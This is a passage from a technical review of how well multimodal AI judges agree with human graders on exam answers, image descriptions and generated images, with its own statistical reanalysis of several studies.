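| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.690 | 0.154 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.634 | −0.013 | 0.881 |

These are Spearman correlations. They differ more between the two text tasks than between exam questions and plots, and human disagreement explains much of the gap between the text tasks. Five human markers barely agreed on how to rank the essays, with an average correlation of 0.054 between pairs of markers.

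The plots were a favourable case for agreement. The judges also saw the notebook that led up to each plot, and the criteria were fairly concrete, such as clear axes and correct units. Quality also varied widely, with AI-generated sets of plots averaging 40.7 points out of 70 and student sets averaging 64.3. The high correlations show that an image task can have better agreement than a text task in the same subject, but not that images are easy to judge in general.

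### The effect of a reference answer

A reference answer raised GPT-4V's correlation on text questions in all seven example settings. With no examples, the correlation rose from 0.607 to 0.696. On image-related questions, it fell from 0.677 to 0.539.

Chance is the simplest explanation for the fall. The reference raised the image correlation in four of the seven settings and lowered it in three. If we again count only 33 independent observations, the interval around 0.539 runs from 0.24 to 0.74, which includes 0.677. A paired analysis of the individual scores could test this more precisely, because the judge graded the same answers with and without the reference.

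GPT-4V's typical distance from the lecturer's score on these questions, measured as root mean squared error, hardly changed, going from 0.30 to 0.28 exam points. The error can change differently from the correlation because it gives more weight to questions worth more points, while the correlation counts all questions equally. A reference could also correct a judge that is too generous overall, which would reduce the error without improving the correlation.

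If the fall is real, it may be because a written reference describes a figure incompletely. A question about a diagram may have several correct answers, and there are many ways to describe a drawing. GPT-4V might then have penalised correct answers that didn't resemble the reference. This is conjecture, since SciEx doesn't test it.

The physics study found a similar problem with text. Giving the judges correct solutions improved the rank correlation for all five that Yeadon and colleagues tested. But the number of answers that received full marks from humans and zero from every judge rose from 9 to 12 out of 1,151. Some of these answers differed from the solution only in rounding or phrasing. When the researchers supplied deliberately false solutions, the judges rejected many correct answers, which shows that they relied heavily on the solutions they were given.

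*Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which official solutions and a rubric improved GPT-4o's grading of photographed handwriting. There is no sign that references generally make grading worse when images are involved.

### Why exam totals agree so well

The best-known figure from SciEx, a correlation of 0.948, is for whole exams. Dinh and colleagues added up each model's question scores on each exam, then compared the totals GPT-4V gave with those the lecturers gave. It is also the highest correlation among 14 settings, the lowest being 0.886.

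Totals agree better partly because errors cancel out. If GPT-4V gives one answer two points too many and another two points too few, the total is still right. Totals also agree better because some models are much better than others. Claude earned 59% of the points on average and LLaVA only 22%, and a difference that large shows up on many questions.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a share $a$ of the variation in the lecturers' scores comes from differences that last through a whole exam, such as one model being better than another. Let $e$ be the variance of the judge's random errors, relative to the variance of the lecturers' scores. For an exam with $k$ equally weighted questions,

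$$r_{\text{exam}} = \sqrt{\frac{a + (1-a)/k}{a + (1-a)/k + e/k}}$$

A correlation of 0.65 on single answers corresponds to $e = 1.37$. With 15 questions per exam, about the average in SciEx, and an assumed $a$ of 0.4, the correlation between totals is 0.91, even though the judge is no better at grading any single answer. If the models were all equally good and the exams equally hard, $a$ would be 0 and the correlation between totals would also be 0.65.

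The 0.948 is therefore good evidence that GPT-4V can tell strong models from weak ones. Its ranking of the seven models matched the lecturers' except that it swapped Mixtral and Qwen. The figure is weak evidence that GPT-4V grades individual answers accurately, and even weaker evidence that it does so when images are involved, because only about a fifth of the questions involve them.

Newer judges show the same gap between totals and single questions:

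- In AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, Claude Opus 4.6 graded handwritten computer graphics exams. On 20 papers, its totals had a correlation of 0.97 with the teacher's, but weighted kappa on single questions ranged from 0.15 to 1.00. On the one drawing question, it gave exactly the teacher's mark to 11 of the 20 students.
- Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, used the same measure for questions and totals in two programming exams, which the judges saw only as text. Gemini Flash-Lite had a Spearman correlation of 0.84 on the totals of one exam and 0.65 on its weakest question. For the stronger Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 0.95 and 0.90.

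The gap can thus be small when the judge grades single questions well, but a high correlation between totals doesn't guarantee this. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Schaus and Ronval, 2026) reports correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1,752 handwritten maths scripts. These are also correlations between totals, so they should be compared with SciEx's 0.948, not its 0.677 for single image-related answers.

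## Image descriptions graded with the picture and with a text in its place

SciEx compared grades on different questions, so its image-related questions may have been easier to grade. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* by having people and models rate the same faulty image descriptions twice, once against the picture and once against a correct written description. Both multimodal judges agreed less with people when everyone worked from the picture. But the experiment was small, and the judges' instructions also differed between the two conditions, so the picture may not be the only cause.

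### How the experiment works

The main experiment used eight photographs, each with a correct one-sentence description in Chinese. Two native speakers wrote four faulty versions of each description, 32 in total, by changing a single character each time. For a photograph of a man in a yellow shirt playing tennis, the faulty versions might describe a woman (a gender error), a boy (age), a coat instead of a shirt (clothing type), or a purple shirt (colour).

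Twenty-five university students rated the descriptions on a slider from 0 to 100, not knowing that every one contained an error. They saw each description with the photograph in the picture condition, and with a correct description instead of the photograph in the text condition.

GPT-4o and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro rated the descriptions in both conditions. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, rated them only in the text condition. All four judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and each rated every description three times.

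Every description is wrong, so the experiment measures how closely judges and people agree on how much each error lowers the rating. A judge could detect all 32 errors and still correlate poorly with people if it rated the severity of the errors differently, so these correlations can't be compared directly with the 0.490 from Chen and colleagues, whose judges graded a mixture of good and bad answers.

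### The drop, and how certain it is

The table gives the correlations for every combination of what the judge saw and what the people saw.

| Judge saw | People saw | GPT-4o, Pearson | GPT-4o, Spearman | Doubao, Pearson | Doubao, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 0.723 | 0.779 | 0.739 | 0.831 |
| Picture | Picture | 0.599 | 0.506 | 0.680 | 0.544 |
| Text | Picture | 0.595 | 0.667 | 0.666 | 0.745 |
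| Picture | Text | 0.432 | 0.426 | 0.365 | 0.236 |

In the first two rows, GPT-4o's Pearson correlation was 0.12 lower with the picture than with the text, and Doubao's was 0.06 lower. Their Spearman correlations fell much further, by 0.27 and 0.29.

With only 32 descriptions per condition, these figures are imprecise. If the descriptions count as independent observations, the 95% interval for GPT-4o's Pearson correlation runs from 0.50 to 0.86 with text and from 0.32 to 0.78 with the picture. By the same rough calculation, only Doubao's Spearman drop is larger than chance would usually produce. Using the same descriptions in both conditions should make the comparison more precise, but having only eight photographs makes it less precise. The fall in all four correlations is some evidence of a real drop, but two judges are too few to show that multimodal judges in general have this problem.

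A judge can have a much lower Spearman than Pearson correlation if it recognises the worst descriptions but puts the others in the wrong order. Suppose people rate five descriptions 10, 50, 52, 54 and 56, and a judge gives them 20, 70, 68, 66 and 64. The Pearson correlation is 0.98 because both put the first description far below the rest. The Spearman correlation is 0 because the judge reversed the order of the other four. Something similar may have happened in the picture condition, but checking would require the scores for individual descriptions.

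### Can a text-only judge stand in for one that sees the picture?

The third row of the table compares judges that read the correct description with people who saw the picture. The judges' scores correlated more strongly with people's ratings when the judges read the description than when they used the picture, with Spearman correlations of 0.667 against 0.506 for GPT-4o and 0.745 against 0.544 for Doubao. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest that giving a judge only text might be more effective, even when the task involves images.

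The Pearson correlations don't support the advice to replace the picture with text. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.595 with text and 0.599 with the picture, and Doubao's was 0.666 with text and 0.680 with the picture. These differences are far too small to favour the picture, but they also show no benefit from removing it.

The DeepSeek models also had mixed results. DeepSeek-V3 had a Spearman correlation of 0.766 with people who saw the picture, and DeepSeek-R1 had 0.753, both well above the two multimodal judges that saw it too. Their Pearson correlations were 0.670 and 0.690, on either side of Doubao's 0.680. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest correlation on only one measure in each condition, Pearson for text and Spearman for pictures, though Sun and colleagues name it the best evaluator for having the highest correlation in both conditions.

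Whether to use a text-only judge depends partly on its purpose. Spearman correlation matters more for choosing the best of several captions, and Pearson when the size of the differences is important. A text-only judge also needs a correct description of each image, which someone has to write or check. In this experiment, the correct description always mentioned the detail that the caption got wrong, so the judge only had to compare two nearly identical sentences, but a real caption can be wrong about something the correct description leaves out.

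The third row also helps to locate the drop, because it uses the same judge scores as the first row and only the people's ratings change. That change alone lowers GPT-4o's Pearson correlation from 0.723 to 0.595, slightly more than the whole drop. Its Spearman correlation falls from 0.779 to 0.667, and then to 0.506 when GPT-4o sees the picture too. So part of the drop occurs because seeing the picture changes how people rate the errors, and a judge may not change its ratings in the same way.

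Sun and colleagues crossed out the results in the fourth row because nobody would use a picture-based judge to predict the ratings of people who saw only text, but these results help show how the picture affects scores. GPT-4o's picture-based scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.599 with the ratings of people who saw the picture and 0.432 with those of people who read the text. For Doubao, the figures were 0.680 and 0.365. If the picture had only added noise to the judges' scores, they should still have matched the text readers' ratings better than the picture viewers'. The picture seems to have moved the judges' scores partly in the same direction as people's.

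### How people and judges weigh errors

Sun and colleagues report statistical estimates that let us calculate the average rating for each type of error. A lower rating means the grader considered the error more severe.

| Error | People, text | People, picture | GPT-4o, text | GPT-4o, picture | Doubao, text | Doubao, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 26 | 25 | 70 | 37 | 44 | 25 |
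| Colour | 38 | 33 | 79 | 48 | 62 | 29 |
| Age | 51 | 53 | 78 | 46 | 66 | 39 |
| Clothing type | 59 | 53 | 87 | 59 | 70 | 35 |

People rated colour and clothing-type errors about six points lower when they saw the picture, while their ratings of gender and age errors hardly changed. GPT-4o rated everything about 30 points lower with the picture, and the drop did not differ significantly between error types (p = 0.68). In both conditions, it was about as lenient on colour errors as on age errors, whereas people considered colour errors much worse.

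Across the four averages in the table, GPT-4o's Pearson correlation with people is 0.91 in the text condition and 0.74 in the picture condition. The correlation between its text-based averages and those of people who saw the picture is 0.76. Most of the drop in correlation therefore comes from people judging the error types differently once they see the picture. GPT-4o's scores fall roughly uniformly across the error types, which can't explain the drop.

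Doubao's drop needs another explanation, because its correlation with people across the four averages is about 0.94 in both conditions. The drop must come mainly from differences among descriptions with the same type of error, for example if people graded one wrong colour much more harshly than another and Doubao did not.

Sun and colleagues conclude that pictures don't influence multimodal judges the way they influence people. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4o than for Doubao. Relative to age errors, seeing the picture lowered people's ratings of colour errors by 7.6 points and clothing-type errors by 7.8. The estimates for Doubao were 6.3 and 7.9. Neither was statistically significant, but Doubao gave three ratings per description and people gave 25, so an effect of the same size was harder to detect. Doubao did differ from people on gender errors. Seeing the picture reduced its penalty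 for these errors relative to age errors.

It isn't clear why people penalise colour errors so heavily. Sun and colleagues suggest that the human brain processes colour through distinct mechanisms that the models lack, but their experiment doesn't test this. van Miltenburg, Lu and colleagues (2020), whose experiment they built on, suggest a simpler explanation in *Gradations of Error Severity in Automatic Image Descriptions*. They propose that blatant colour errors are easy to see at a glance, while gender errors draw strong reactions because of their social importance. The visibility of colour errors would explain why they seemed worse when people had the picture in front of them.

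GPT-4o may also have sometimes failed to notice the wrong colour. The models had to give a reason for each score, but Sun and colleagues don't report whether those reasons mentioned the error. We therefore can't tell whether GPT-4o misread the picture or saw the error and considered it minor.

Human graders also differ on which errors are most severe. In the 2020 experiment, 61 Chinese speakers rated descriptions of seven photographs while seeing both the picture and the correct description. Descriptions with colour errors had the lowest average rating (36.5), followed by those with errors in gender (41.0), clothing type (45.9) and age (50.6). Sun and colleagues' students rated gender errors lowest, so a judge that matched one group's order would not match the other's.

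Some of the severity may come from the wording rather than the image. Van Miltenburg and colleagues found that calling an adult a child lowered ratings nine points more than calling a child an adult. They suspect this is because the sentences used a polite Chinese classifier that sounds odd for children.

They also ask whether an automatic measure should copy human judgments of severity. It should if the aim is to predict how people will react to a caption. A measure of factual accuracy can defensibly give the same score to every description with one wrong fact, although a judge that did this would show no agreement with people in these experiments.

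### The instructions changed with the picture

People used the same slider in both conditions, but the models received different instructions. In the text condition, the models had to consider how close the description was in meaning to the correct one, how much of the information it covered and how reasonable the wording was. In the picture condition, they only had to give a subjective judgment of overall quality.

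This could account for much of GPT-4o's 30-point difference between conditions. A sentence that differs from the correct one by a single character is very close to it in meaning, so the text prompt naturally leads to a high score. The picture prompt gives no such reason for leniency. The difference in prompts could also affect the correlations, because a judge with specific criteria may rank descriptions more consistently than one that has to choose its own.

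Sun and colleagues also mention that GPT-4o and Doubao are closed systems, whose developers may use different internal models to process text and images. A cleaner test would use the same criteria in both prompts and an open model that researchers can run themselves.

People responded faster when they saw the picture than when they had to read a second sentence. So even if reading two sentences side by side is easier for a language model, it may not be easier for a human grader.

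### Tests with other kinds of answers

The advice to leave out the picture doesn't apply to safety grading. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) had judges decide whether 400 answers to potentially dangerous requests were safe. They ran each judge with and without the image, and with and without a reference answer. The results are macro F1 scores, which give equal weight to a judge's performance on safe and unsafe answers, even though safe answers are more common.

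| Judge | No reference, text only | No reference, with image | Reference, text only | Reference, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The image helped in three of the four comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. We'd expect it to help when the request depends on the image. For example, when "Should I jump in front of this?" accompanies a photograph of a train, a judge without the photograph has to guess what "this" refers to. Sun and colleagues' text-only judges always received a correct description, so they never had to guess. In the safety study, the reference answer often names the danger, which may be why the image made less difference when the judge had that answer.

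The same study found that images can also reduce agreement between people. Two graders had a weighted kappa of 0.68 on answers to requests with images and 0.81 on answers to the same requests in text form. The models answered the two versions differently, so the answers to the image requests may have been harder to grade. Even so, a judge could agree less with humans on images partly because the humans agree less with each other. Sun and colleagues don't report how well their students agreed with each other in each condition, so we can't check this in their experiment.

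For longer captions, adding a correct description to the picture barely changed how often the AI judge agreed with people. In *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o compared pairs of detailed captions. With ties included, it agreed with human preferences 62.8% of the time when given only the picture and 62.7% when also given a human-written description. Two people agreed with each other 68.3% of the time on a smaller sample. The description did slightly improve GPT-4o's ranking of the models that wrote the captions, raising its Spearman correlation with the human ranking from 0.930 to 0.943.

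If misreading the picture were GPT-4o's main problem here, a correct description should have helped more. But a detailed caption makes many claims, and the human description won't settle all of them. Cheng and colleagues also didn't test GPT-4o with the description alone, so their results don't show whether text could replace the picture. Their human graders also had trouble. They were too inconsistent when scoring from 1 to 5, so the team switched to pairwise comparison.

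### Agreement on separate criteria

In all these studies, each judge gave a single overall verdict. Asking about several criteria separately can show where a judge and people disagree. *Multimodal QUD* (Wu, Rudman and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that a reader might ask after seeing a figure in a scientific paper. QUD stands for "question under discussion", a term from linguistics. Seventeen researchers assessed questions about their own papers, and GPT-5-mini graded the same questions with access to the figure, its caption and the relevant text.

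Agreement varied widely by criterion. The kappa was 0.83 for whether the figure is useful for resolving the question, but only 0.40 for whether the figure and caption answer it without the rest of the paper. Wu and colleagues used Randolph's version of kappa, which assumes that graders choosing at random would pick every label equally often. For a yes-or-no criterion, it equals twice the observed agreement minus one.

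That version can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. The table therefore also shows how often a judge would match the experts if it always gave their most common label, calculated from the experts' label counts. The last column gives the kappa between two experts on about 40 questions, before they discussed their standards.

| Criterion | Judge and experts, kappa | Judge and experts, agreement | Always the most common label | Two experts, kappa |
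|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure is useful | 0.83 | 91% | 91% | 0.75 |
| Answer is correct | 0.64 | 82% | 85% | 0.95 |
| Figure and caption answer the question | 0.40 | 70% | 52% | 0.35 |
| Question matters to the paper's argument | 0.28 | 64% | 91% | 0.50 |

The 0.83 is weak evidence of the judge's skill, because answering "useful" every time would have done about as well. The 0.40 is better evidence, since the judge did 18 points better than it would have by always choosing the most common label. The 0.40 is also close to the agreement between the two experts, so the low agreement seems to come more from an ambiguous criterion than from a failure to read the figure. The judge fell furthest short of human agreement on whether the answer was correct, where the experts almost always agreed.

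The two experts' kappa on whether the figure answers the question rose from 0.35 to 0.90 after they discussed the guidelines and one adjusted their ratings. Much of their disagreement had been about how strict to be. GPT-5-mini received only a short yes-or-no question on this point, and a more precise definition might have raised its agreement too.

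## Answers that are themselves images, and graders who disagree about them

When the answer is an image, the judge has no written claim to check against a picture. It has to work out from the request what the image should show, look for it, and notice faults the request doesn't mention, such as a hand with six fingers. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), the best judge chose the answer people preferred about three quarters of the time, on pairs where people almost always agreed with each other. On other images, people disagree so much that no judge could match all of them.

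The judge has to check whether the image shows what the user asked for (prompt adherence), whether the bodies are possible (anatomy), whether a requested watercolour looks like one (style), and whether the generator left defects such as garbled lettering (artefacts). Some of this is a matter of taste, so low agreement can mean either that the judge misread the image or that the graders don't share a standard.

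### Pairs that people agree about

Multimodal RewardBench 2 has 1,000 pairs of answers for each of four tasks. In the first, a model generates an image from a written request, and in the second it edits one to three existing images. In the third, it produces interleaved text and pictures, such as an illustrated story. In the fourth, it solves reasoning problems about images and may draw sketches as it works.

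For the first three tasks, Hu and colleagues began by removing easy pairs. Nine judges compared each pair in both orders, and the team dropped any pair for which at least 90% of the verdicts were the same. Three professional annotators then rated their preference on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had produced which answer. The team discarded a pair if the ratings differed widely, the average was too close to the middle of the scale, or the vote was tied. About half of the annotated pairs remained.

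The reasoning problems have correct answers, so the annotators assessed each response separately. In each pair, the preferred response had the right answer, and none of the three annotators found a major error in its reasoning. The other response had a wrong answer, or a right answer with seriously flawed reasoning.

The table shows how often five of the judges chose the preferred answer. Guessing would score 50%.

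| Judge | Text to image | Image editing | Interleaved | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% |

The paper summarises this as 75–80% for Gemini 3 Pro and over 90% for humans. The Gemini figure is accurate apart from rounding. The human figure is the agreement between annotators after the team had removed the disputed pairs, which was 95.6% on the three generation tasks. Reviewers had also rechecked flagged disagreements and corrected some of the ratings. Two people comparing generated images without such filtering would agree less often.

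Because people agreed about nearly all of the pairs left after filtering, human disagreement can explain only a small part of the 20 to 26% of pairs that Gemini 3 Pro got wrong. But removing the easy pairs made the judges look worse than they would in ordinary use. If a third of all pairs were easy and a judge got 95% of those right, a score of 75% on the rest would become about 82% overall.

These figures probably also understate how well the best judges of late 2026 perform. The average across the four tasks rose from 59.7% for GPT-4o to 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, which is about a year and a half newer.

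The judges tend to repeat the same mistakes from run to run. When Hu and colleagues took the majority of nine verdicts instead of one, accuracy rose by at most 1.2 points. The judges did better when the two answers came from different models, as in the text comparisons by Zheng and colleagues. For generated images, Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7% of those pairs and 70.4% of pairs from the same model. It also did better on edits that added a lot of text to an image (85%) than on edits that combined several images (69%); spelling is easier to verify than whether a combined picture looks right.

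In reasoning-task pairs with one right and one wrong answer, GPT-5 chose the right one 80% of the time when both answers were text and 67% when both included pictures. Gemini 3 Pro scored 82% and 85%, so the drop seems to depend on the judge. Each figure comes from a different set of 238 pairs, and the pairs with pictures could have been harder, but then we'd expect Gemini 3 Pro to have done worse on them too.

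When only one response included pictures, the judges tended to choose it regardless of quality. GPT-5 was right 88% of the time when the better response had pictures, but only 39% of the time when it was text alone, worse than guessing. Gemini 3 Pro had the same bias, but its gap was smaller, at less than 20 points.

A judge that makes this many errors can still be useful for choosing among several answers. When GPT-5 chose the best of eight images from the generator FLUX, FLUX's score on a separate image benchmark rose from 73% to 79%.

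### Text, images, audio and video under one judge

Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026), in *Modality Maturity Index*, used the same judge to grade generated text and generated images, which allows a more direct comparison of the two. They gave three models tools for producing images, audio and video, and collected 1,499 outputs. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each output on one rubric criterion at a time, and an output counted as correct only if it fully met every criterion. Human graders called each output correct or incorrect without seeing the rubric.

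| Output | Scott's pi | Agreement | Number of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.31 | 74.4% | 281 |
| Audio | 0.45 | 73.6% | 284 |
| Text | 0.34 | 70.9% | 519 |
| Image | 0.28 | 66.5% | 415 |
| All | 0.41 | 70.8% | 1,499 |

Agreement was 4.4 points lower for images than for text. If we treat the outputs as independent, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 10 points, so chance could account for it. The true uncertainty is larger, because up to three models answered the same prompt.

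The overall pi of 0.41 follows from how often the graders used each label. Both the judge and the humans marked between 50% and 60% of the outputs correct. Taking 55% as the average, the chance agreement is

$$p_e = 0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.505$$

and therefore

$$\pi = \frac{0.708 - 0.505}{1 - 0.505} = 0.41$$

Chance alone would produce agreement on about half of the outputs, and the judge achieved 41% of the possible improvement over chance.

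The same formula shows that, after allowing for chance, the judge was hardly better on video than on images, although it agreed with humans eight percentage points more often. A pi of 0.31 with 74.4% agreement implies a chance agreement of about 63%, which would arise if roughly three quarters of the verdicts on videos were the same.

The overall pi is also higher than the pi for text, images or video alone. The average across the four kinds of output, weighted by the number of outputs of each kind, is only 0.34. Pooling raises pi because some kinds of output are wrong more often than others, and both graders' verdicts reflect that. A judge could get a higher overall pi this way without being any better at telling a good image from a bad one.

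Patel and colleagues examined a small sample of the disagreements. When the judge accepted an output that the human rejected, the output was usually an edited image or video that didn't stay true to the original. The judge had also received the original, but the guidelines for writing the rubrics prohibited any criterion that required looking at it, so no criterion could directly test whether the rest of a photograph was unchanged. When the judge rejected an output that the human accepted, the cause was often a rubric that didn't allow for every good answer.

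So some of the disagreement comes from the rubrics and not from the judge's vision. The strict rule for combining criteria made little difference, since the best alternative threshold raised agreement only to 73.2%. There is no figure for how often two human graders would have agreed, so we can't tell how close 66.5% is to the best possible result for images. Google models produced the images, audio and video, and the judge may have favoured outputs from its own model family.

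### What people and judges look for

For *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025), more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images from 14 open generators, rating each pair on six attributes and overall. The AI judges, all from 2024, answered the same questions on the same five-level scale. The table gives their Pearson correlations with the human ratings.

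| Attribute | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Requested objects are present | 0.501 | 0.467 |
| Objects are in the right arrangement | 0.467 | 0.397 |
| Anatomy | 0.398 | 0.390 |
| Aesthetics | 0.376 | 0.338 |
| Artefacts | 0.349 | 0.361 |
| Style | 0.337 | 0.336 |
| Overall | 0.461 | 0.407 |

Both judges' ratings came closest to people's on whether the requested objects were present. But people's overall preference was least related to this attribute and strongly correlated with the other five, especially aesthetics. Claude's overall ratings, by contrast, were closely tied to the presence of objects.

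Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that judges and people evaluate images differently. That fits the data, but the correlations don't directly measure how much weight anyone gives an attribute. If both images in most pairs contained the requested objects, whether the objects were present couldn't have affected people's preferences much. People's attribute ratings may also be correlated because someone who likes an image tends to rate everything about it more highly. GPT-4o's attribute ratings were only weakly correlated, which could mean that it separates the attributes more cleanly or that its ratings are noisier.

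The researchers then tested some attributes separately, using artificial images. For anatomy, they posed a 3D model of the human body, with normal joints in half the images and impossible ones in the other half. For arrangement, the judge had to say whether two household objects were in the stated positions. For style, it had to say whether an image matched one of six styles, such as anime.

| Test | Human evaluator | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best model trained for the task |
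|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 78.2% | 51.6% | 52.0% | 57.6% |
| Arrangement | 99% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 91.2% |
| Style | 79% | 61.8% | 60.4% | 81.8% |

No general-purpose judge did meaningfully better than guessing on anatomy. They often called energetic but possible poses, such as kicking a football, anatomically incorrect. When Parthasarathy and colleagues asked the judges to state the joint angles before deciding, the angles were reasonable, but accuracy stayed between 46% and 54%. The judges could describe a pose without being able to tell whether it was physically possible, so failing to see the limbs doesn't seem to be the whole problem.

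GPT-4o's correlation of 0.398 for anatomy in the real image pairs may therefore reflect other visible faults. Generators that draw bad hands often make other mistakes, and people's ratings of anatomy and artefacts were weakly related. The human score of 78.2% also suggests that the anatomy test wasn't as easy for people as the paper claims.

Small models trained only to predict human preferences did about as well here as the general-purpose judges. One, PickScore, had an overall correlation of 0.498, slightly above GPT-4o's. But on the newer and harder images in Multimodal RewardBench 2, PickScore was right only 58.6% of the time, compared with 70.5% for GPT-5. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models lose accuracy because they learned from images made by older generators.

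### The wording of the prompt

A judge's accuracy on generated images can also depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues, in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, had GPT-4o compare images using different versions of the same instruction. It agreed with people on 66.7% of pairs when the version was chosen at random, and on 81.2% when they used the version that did best on a small set of labelled examples. This 14.5-point difference is larger than the four-to-eight-point gap between the best-known text and image results for pairwise comparison.

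The main aim of the study was to improve calibration, meaning that a judge's confidence matches how often it is right. If a judge is 90% confident about 100 pairs but right on only 70, it is overconfident by 20 points. The expected calibration error sorts the verdicts into groups by confidence and averages the gap in each group, weighted by size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

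One way to reduce this error is to ask the same question in several ways and combine the answers. Slyman and colleagues let the weight of each wording depend on the image, because a prompt that mentions lighting and focus may suit photographs better than drawings. Their method has four steps:

1. An image encoder, a model that turns pictures into lists of numbers, places similar images close together, and a clustering algorithm divides them into groups.
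2. GPT-4o compares a few pairs that people have already labelled, once with each prompt.
3. For each group of images, the method gives more weight to prompts that assigned a high probability to the human choice. A penalty stops it from relying on a single prompt without strong evidence.
4. For a new image, it combines the groups' weights according to how similar the image is to each group.

If $p(y \mid x, a)$ is the probability that the judge gives to choice $y$ for image $x$ under prompt $a$, $w_{za}$ is the weight of that prompt in group $z$, and $p(z \mid x)$ is the degree to which the image belongs to the group, the final probability is

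$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x) \sum_a w_{za}\, p(y \mid x, a)$$

The table shows results on 14,400 comparisons from HPSv2, a dataset of human preferences between generated images. The combined methods used ten prompts, and every method that learned from labels had 20 labelled pairs.

| Method | Accuracy | Kappa | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random prompt | 66.7% | 0.315 | 0.260 |
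| Best single prompt | 81.2% | 0.610 | 0.127 |
| Plain average of the prompts | 80.4% | 0.600 | 0.142 |
| Same learned weights for every image | 81.0% | 0.602 | 0.114 |
| Weights that depend on the image | 82.0% | 0.627 | 0.091 |

Letting the weights vary by image added only one point of accuracy over using the same weights for every image, but it cut the calibration error by a fifth. Better calibration lets a developer accept the judge's confident verdicts and send the rest to people, though it doesn't improve the judge's reading of the image. Using 4 groups gave almost the same results as using 64.

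The judge remained overconfident in cases where it should have had no preference. Slyman and colleagues paired images that fit the same caption equally well but showed people of different ages, genders or backgrounds. If neither image is better, an unbiased judge should be 50% confident. With 20 labelled pairs, average confidence was 84% for a random prompt, 70% for the image-dependent method and 66% for the plain average.

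### How human disagreement limits a judge

The human ceiling on a judge's correlation with its graders follows from the attenuation formula. Write a human score as $x = t + e$, where $t$ is the part that the graders share and $e$ is random error. The reliability $\rho$ of the scores is the fraction of their variance that comes from $t$:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_x^2}$$

If two graders make equally large but unrelated errors, their scores share only $t$. The covariance of the scores is then $\sigma_t^2$, and their correlation is $\rho$. So we can estimate reliability by having two people grade the same answers.

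Let $y$ be the judge's score. If it is unrelated to the human errors, its covariance with $x$ is the same as its covariance with $t$, which gives

$$r_{xy} = \frac{\text{cov}(t,y)}{\sigma_x \sigma_y} = r_{ty}\,\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_x} = r_{ty}\sqrt{\rho}$$

The correlation $r_{ty}$ can't exceed 1, so the human ceiling is $\sqrt{\rho}$. For graders who correlate at 0.50 with each other, it is 0.71.

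Averaging the scores of $k$ graders raises the ceiling, because their errors partly cancel out. The reliability of the average is

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Averaging five such graders raises reliability from 0.50 to 0.83 and the correlation ceiling from 0.71 to 0.91. Two studies with equally good judges can therefore report different correlations just because one averaged more graders.

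The formula suggests that human disagreement wasn't the main reason for GPT-4o's low correlations in the study of image attributes. On a subset of the images, Parthasarathy and colleagues compared the AI researchers' ratings with those of college students and found correlations between 0.75 and 0.88, depending on the attribute. If these hold for the whole dataset, the ceiling lies between 0.87 and 0.94. Dividing GPT-4o's overall correlation of 0.461 by the lower ceiling, which corrects more generously for human error, gives 0.53, still only about half of a perfect correlation.

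### Two groups with different standards

The attenuation formula treats disagreement as random error, which isn't appropriate when people consistently apply different standards. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied such differences in *Jury Duty* using VOIR DIRE, a benchmark of 626 generated images with questions that have no factual answer. Half the images show American scenes of food, fashion and architecture, and half show matching scenes from mainland China. Many Americans, for example, associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in China often see it as fresh and reliable.

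Five American and five Chinese annotators answered each question on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement within each group was high. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. But the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average.

If we treat alpha as a rough estimate of a single grader's reliability, the highest correlation a judge could reach with one grader is 0.93 for the American group and 0.86 for the Chinese group. With the average of all five graders, it is 0.98 and 0.97. Random error therefore can't explain the lack of agreement between the groups, and correcting for it only changes the correlation between them from −0.12 to −0.13.

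The two groups evaluated the images differently, even though both recognised what the images showed. When asked to place each image on a scale from Chinese to American, both groups put the American scenes clearly on one side and the Chinese scenes on the other.

Because of this, no judge can match both groups well. If the two sets of ratings have a correlation of $r_{AB}$, the highest correlation that a judge can have with both at once is

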